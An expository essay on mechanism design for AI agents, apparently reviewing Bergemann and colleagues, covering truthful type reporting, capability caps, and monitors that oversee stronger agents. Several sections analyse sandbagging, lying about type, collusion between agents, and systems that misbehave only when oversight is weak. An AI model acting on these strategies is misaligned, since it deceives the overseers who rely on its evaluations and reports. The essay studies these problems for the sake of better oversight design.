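A designer could use interviews, staged trials, menus of contracts and other mechanisms, too many to compare. By the revelation principle, the designer needs to consider only mechanisms that ask the agent for its type (here, its aims and abilities) and then recommend a plan, under rules that make it best for the agent to answer truthfully and follow the plan. Whatever any other mechanism can achieve in equilibrium, one of these can achieve too.

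To prove this, we start with any mechanism and the agent's best strategy in it. We then write a program that takes the agent's reported type as input, plays the original mechanism as that type would have, and outputs the resulting plan. If an agent could gain by misreporting its type, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by playing as the other type, so its strategy there wouldn't have been the best one. The proof needs one assumption about evidence, that a type able to pose as another can send every message the other could.

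A mechanism has to secure honesty and obedience jointly because an agent can combine a lie with disobedience. Suppose an AI agent takes over the product head's job and gets the head's original payoffs, 10 from launching a sound product and 5 from launching a faulty one. It knows which products are faulty. The firm has to reward it before any fault appears, so the reward can depend only on what the agent reports and does. If the firm knows these payoffs, a reward of 7 for cancelling will lead the agent to launch the sound products and cancel the faulty ones.

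This works because the agent gains more from sound launches than from faulty ones. In general, let aₖ be the action the designer wants after the agent receives signal sₖ, and let U(a, s) be the agent's own payoff from action a after signal s. When the designer knows the agent's type, suitable rewards exist exactly when the agent couldn't raise its total payoff by rotating the actions among the signals:

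Σₖ [U(aₖ, sₖ) − U(aₖ₊₁, sₖ)] ≥ 0

for every loop of signals, meaning a list whose last member leads back to the first. For the launch the sum is (10 − 0) + (0 − 5) = 5. An agent that gained 5 from a sound launch and 10 from a faulty one would give −5, and no reward for cancelling would make it launch only the sound products.

Suppose the agent might instead be eager, gaining 20 from a sound launch and 15 from a faulty one. An eager agent needs a reward of 15 to 20 for cancelling, while the original, cautious agent needs 5 to 10. The firm asks the agent which type it is, and offers 15 for cancelling if it answers "eager" and 10 if it answers "cautious". If nine in ten products are sound, an agent that answers honestly averages 10 if it is cautious and 19.5 if it is eager.

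If agents always followed the recommended plan, even after lying, a bonus of 0.5 for answering "cautious" would keep both types of agent honest. But a cautious agent can call itself eager and cancel everything, which earns 15. To prevent that, the firm would have to raise the bonus to 5. An eager agent would then call itself cautious, launch everything and end up 5 better off.

The general condition on reports has the same form as the one on signals. Let G(t, t′) be the average payoff of type t if it claims to be t′ and then does whatever suits it best. The designer needs

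Σₖ [G(tₖ, tₖ) − G(tₖ, tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0

for every loop of types in which each can pose as the next. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with finitely many types and rewards that don't depend on the state, a designer can implement a plan exactly when every type meets the condition on signals and some choice of the supporting rewards also meets this one. A 1987 result by Rochet is the special case in which any type can pose as any other, all have the same actions, and the agent learns nothing after reporting.

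In the example, the sum is (10 − 15) + (19.5 − 19.5) = −5, and no other rewards that secure obedience give a higher sum. The firm therefore can't get the right launches from both types. It could offer everyone 16 for cancelling. An eager agent would then behave as the firm wants, but a cautious one would never launch anything. If the two types are equally likely, the firm would average 18 instead of 36, before subtracting the rewards.

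A test that only eager agents can pass would solve the problem. The firm could pay an agent 17 for cancelling if it passes and 7 if it fails. An eager agent averages 19.7 if it passes and obeys, compared with 19.5 if it fails on purpose and launches everything. A cautious agent can't claim to be eager, so the loop disappears.

### When does it pay to ask about ability?

Once a system is in use, its designer may control what it is allowed to do but not what it finds rewarding. Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from 2024 and 2025 in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made deployment depend on how capable a system appeared in evaluations. If a lower score brings more freedom, a capable agent has a reason to underperform on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

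Their model resembles the marketing budget, where the agent knows the best budget and wants to exceed it by b. An owner who knows b should cap the budget at 1 − b if b is below one half. Now suppose half of all agents are able, meaning they can run a campaign of any size, and half are limited, meaning they can't spend more than 0.9. One kind has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4. The table shows the owner's average loss.

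| | Best cap, limited agent | Best cap, able agent | Loss if the owner knows the type | Loss if the owner asks | Loss with one cap for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able agents less biased | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Able agents more biased | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

In the top row, a limited agent would like the looser cap but can't prove it has the ability required, and an able agent doesn't want to pose as a limited one. The owner therefore does as well as if the agent's type were visible. In the bottom row, an able agent would pose as a limited one to get the cap of 0.9, so the owner can't give limited agents a looser cap than able ones. The best policy is then a cap of 0.71 for everybody, and the owner gains nothing by asking agents about their ability.

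Bergemann and colleagues prove the same results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias rises with ability and then falls, the best policy sets one cap for agents in a middle range of ability and a looser cap for the most capable, who can prove they belong to the less biased group.

The discouraging half of this result depends on the designer being able to offer only permissions. When abilities can be ranked from lowest to highest and nobody can fake a higher one, no two types can each pose as the other, so the general condition on reports is always met. A designer who could also give rewards would reward agents for showing what they can do. In the bottom row, a bonus worth about 0.13 to an able agent would make up for the tighter cap.

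The encouraging half assumes that bias is a known function of ability, but the paper doesn't estimate that function for real systems. If equally capable agents had different aims, a test of capability couldn't tell them apart.

### Better aligned or better understood?

Bergemann and colleagues next assume that every agent can do everything and that the designer knows only how a training method tends to turn out. The method produces agents whose bias b has mean m and variance v. They call the mean a measure of alignment and treat a low variance as interpretability. If the agent has full discretion, the average loss is m² + v. The best cap for everyone is

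1 − √(m² + v),

provided that no agent's bias exceeds the cap. The two quantities are therefore perfect substitutes in setting the cap, since a designer who learns that v has risen by 0.01 and m² has fallen by 0.01 should leave it alone.

They are complements in value, so improving one makes it more worthwhile to improve the other. The table gives the average loss under the best cap when bias is equally likely to be one standard deviation above or below its mean.

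| | Mean bias 0.3 | Mean bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 0.0568 | 0.0436 |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0549 | 0.0332 |
| Saving from greater certainty | 0.0018 | 0.0104 |

A better-aligned agent gets a looser cap, so its remaining unpredictability does more damage. Under full discretion, the saving would be 0.03 in both columns.

In this model, a designer can do worse with an agent whose bias is known than with one whose bias is uncertain. An agent with a bias of exactly 0.35 causes an average loss of 0.065. One that is equally likely to have a bias of 0.15 or 0.55 causes an average loss of 0.062, because the cap restrains the more biased agent while the less biased one uses its freedom well. But these figures compare two training methods that produce different agents. If the designer could examine each agent from the second method and learn its bias, the loss would fall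 to 0.051. Studying an agent can't hurt a designer who remains free to ignore the findings, and most interpretability research studies agents in this way.

### Scoring agents on each other's reports

When there are several agents, each one's private information may reveal something about what the others know. Suppose two AI agents test a product that is as likely to be faulty as sound. A sound product passes both tests, and a faulty one fails exactly one of them. Each agent sees only its own test result and wants to launch the product regardless of that result. An agent whose test failed knows that the other test passed, while an agent whose test passed puts the chance that the other passed at two thirds.

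The firm can treat each agent's report as a forecast of the other's report and reward it using a proper scoring rule. An agent whose test passed earns an average reward of 5/9 by telling the truth and 3/9 by lying, while one whose test failed averages 1 by telling the truth and 7/9 by lying. The firm also deducts from the reward whatever the agent gains from launching, and allows only the action that the reports indicate. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium in which the firm launches every sound product and no faulty ones.

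Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can implement any feasible plan this way if agents of different types hold different beliefs about the other agents. The scale of the scores must be at least M/δ, where M is the most an agent could otherwise gain by lying and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. If M is 1, a scale of 4.5 is enough in the example. If an agent whose test passed were instead 99 per cent sure that the other's had passed, the scale would have to be 5,000.

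Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Suppose one agent always reports a failure and the other always reports a pass, whatever they find. Neither can raise its score by changing its own report, and the firm never launches anything. The theorem shows only that the desired behaviour is one of the equilibria, and the paper leaves ruling out others, including collusion, to future work.

The construction draws on Crémer and McLean's 1988 result that an auctioneer can sometimes capture the whole value of a sale when bidders' values are correlated. Suppose each of two bidders values an item at 10 or 4 and believes that the other has the same value with probability 0.6. If the winner pays the loser's bid, a bidder with the higher value expects to gain 2.4 and one with the lower value expects nothing. The auctioneer can recover the 2.4 by making a bet a condition of entry. Each bidder pays 7.2 if the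 rival bids 10 and receives 4.8 if the rival bids 4. On average, the bet costs a bidder with the higher value 2.4 and one with the lower value nothing. Neither bidder can influence the outcome of their own bet, so both still bid honestly.

The standard objection is that these bets become absurdly large when the correlation is weak. If the probability were 0.51 instead of 0.6, each bidder would either pay 75 or receive 72 in an auction for an item worth at most 10. People who dislike risk or have little money would stay away. The auctioneer must also know exactly how bidders' beliefs depend on their values.

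Bergemann and colleagues answer the problem of money by arguing that a designer can reward an AI agent without limit and without spending anything. Their designer also doesn't try to recover what the agents gain, so the types only need to have different beliefs, whereas Crémer and McLean also had to rule out any type whose beliefs are a mixture of other types' beliefs. But the designer still has to know what each type believes about the others, and Bergemann and colleagues see a need for mechanisms that rely less on such detail.

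### Letting agents correct each other

Agents can also discipline each other through their actions. Suppose two agents each set a budget, both know the best amount, and one wants to overspend by 0.2 while the other wants to underspend by 0.2. Without intervention, they cause a combined loss of 0.08. If the owner deducts 4.5 times the squared gap between the two budgets from each agent's reward, one overspends by only 0.02, the other underspends by only 0.02, and the loss falls to 0.0008. By increasing the multiplier, the owner can bring both budgets as close to the best amount as they like.

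The owner only needs to know here that the biases are equal and opposite, not how large they are. In the general version, the two biases must lie on a known curve along which one falls as the other rises, so that the gap between the agents' actions reveals both. If both agents wanted to overspend by 0.2, they would agree, leaving no gap to penalise, and the loss would stay at 0.08. Two product heads on the same bonus fail to correct each other for much the same reason. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases can take any values.

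Alternatively, a weaker AI system can monitor a stronger one. In the model, the monitor can't do the work and doesn't know the best budget, but it sees the stronger agent's bias exactly, perhaps by reading its reasoning. Suppose the monitor itself would like to overspend by 0.1. The table shows the owner's average loss for three levels of authority.

| The monitor may | Stronger agent unbiased | Stronger agent has a bias of 0.3 |
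|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which budgets to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the reward schedule | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards replaces the stronger agent's bias with its own. This is worthwhile only if the stronger agent is biased often enough. With these figures, approval alone is best if the chance that the stronger agent is biased is below 9 per cent, and controlling rewards is best if it is above 12 per cent.

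The designer can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the stronger agent might have. Each schedule cancels the bias it is meant for, but also allows two extreme actions, one far too high and one far too low, which appeal to the stronger agent only if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. For example, if the true bias is 0.3 and the monitor prefers overspending by 0.1, picking the schedule for a bias of 0.2 would produce that overspending. But it would also lead the stronger agent to choose an extreme budget of 1.6 in one case out of ten, which would triple the monitor's average loss to 0.03. The monitor therefore picks the right schedule, and the stronger agent spends the best amount. The designer only has to know a limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

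The proof is elegant, but the design is worrying because it works by leaving a harmful action available. If the monitor honestly mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.28, the stronger agent takes the extreme action in 2 per cent of cases. The owner's average loss is then 0.0078, about twenty times the loss from the same mistake if the extreme actions were forbidden.

### Will the agent respond to the rule?

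The designer's commitment matters most in this last mechanism. Once the monitor has picked the right schedule, the designer would like to forbid the extreme actions after all, and a monitor that expected this would go back to picking the wrong one. Developers often retrain and restrict their systems in response to what they learn, so an agent has little reason to treat today's rule as final. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may revise a mechanism after seeing what agents do, and call for a dynamic theory.

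The evidence cited for stable preferences includes the experiments of Mazeika and colleagues and a 2023 study in which GPT's choices often passed economists' standard tests of consistency. But preferences that depend on the prompt are a serious problem here, because an agent usually reports its preferences under one prompt and acts under another. A mechanism that is used to elicit preferences in an interview and relies on them in deployment depends on those preferences staying the same.

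An agent might respond to rewards because it understands how its score affects its later treatment, or because selection has shaped its behaviour without any such understanding. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and miss the others, the systems that remain will tend to be ones that misbehave only when oversight is weak. When the response comes from selection, the rewards have to be in force during training, and announcing them afterwards achieves nothing. Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment suggests that announcing a reward can have little effect even on a model that can read the announcement.

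Designers also can't always make rewards as large as they want. During training, a developer can assign a score of 5,000 instead of 4.5, but some training methods rescale scores before learning from them, so a larger score doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. Outside training, the designer can offer only things the agent already values, and those have limits.

### Agents that learn instead of optimising

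Most of these theorems assume an agent that works out its best response to a rule. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) instead studied an agent that learns from experience over many rounds, with a principal who doesn't commit to anything. They measure the agent's learning by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned on average by sticking to one response for each signal, chosen in hindsight.

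Much of the classic guarantee still holds. Let U* be what the principal would earn from an agent that responded perfectly. With payoffs on a scale of about 0 to 1, a principal who uses one suitable rule in every round earns at least U* minus an amount proportional to √δ, where δ is the agent's average regret per round. The square root appears because an agent with an average regret of 0.01 may be losing 0.1 through a mistake in one round out of ten. The principal might lose 1 each time, which averages 0.1 per round, the square root of 0.01. With standard learning methods, halving the principal's shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

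A small regret for the agent can mean a large loss for the firm. If the reward for cancelling is 7, the cautious agent loses only 2 by launching a faulty product, while the firm loses 1,000. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 per product could be launching a tenth of the faulty products, which would lose the firm an average of 10 per product out of the 36 it should earn.

Learning can also leave the agent open to exploitation. An agent that favours whatever has worked best on average so far is slow to notice a change, so a principal can build up a good record for some action and then take advantage of that record. Lin and Chen construct a case in which the principal earns well over U* this way. In their main example, persuasion, the principal is an adviser and the learner is the person taking the advice, so a decision-maker who trusts an adviser on its average record is in the same position.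 They prove that a stricter kind of learning, with no swap regret, prevents this in the long run. Having no swap regret means that the learner couldn't have gained much by switching from one action to another every time it chose the first.

These results cover agents with no private information. Lin and Chen point to earlier work in which a principal could earn much more than U* from a privately informed agent, even one with no swap regret. Their theorems therefore don't establish that learning will lead an agent with hidden aims to the outcome that the classic theory predicts.

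Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, also dropped the assumption that both sides start with the same beliefs about the world. Their principal forecasts the state of the world and chooses a contract as if the forecast were correct. The actual states may follow any sequence, even one chosen to work against the principal. The principal's regret is how much more it could have earned by using a single fixed contract throughout, given how the agent would have behaved under that contract.

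Near-ties between the agent's options make its choice hard to predict. Suppose a job is worth 10 if the agent works and 4 if it shirks, and working costs the agent 3. At a share of 50 per cent, the agent is indifferent, and the principal gets 5 or 2 depending on which it chooses. Raising the share to 52 per cent makes working clearly better for the agent and guarantees the principal 4.8. Adjusting output-sharing contracts in this way makes the principal's average regret shrink towards zero. The proven bound on that regret shrinks slowly, and halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

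The principal in this model never reacts to the agent's past actions, so the agent can't gain by behaving well now to win a better contract later. This means the principal can't grant autonomy based on a track record, which Bergemann and colleagues count as a kind of report. The guarantee also requires the agent to have no swap regret and no secret information. The second condition means that the agent's actions must not track the state of the world more closely than the principal's recommendations do. Collina and colleagues prove that having no swap regret isn't enough alone, because an agent with foreknowledge could use that knowledge selectively to leave the principal with lasting regret. An AI agent that knows which products are faulty when the firm doesn't has the kind of information this guarantee excludes.
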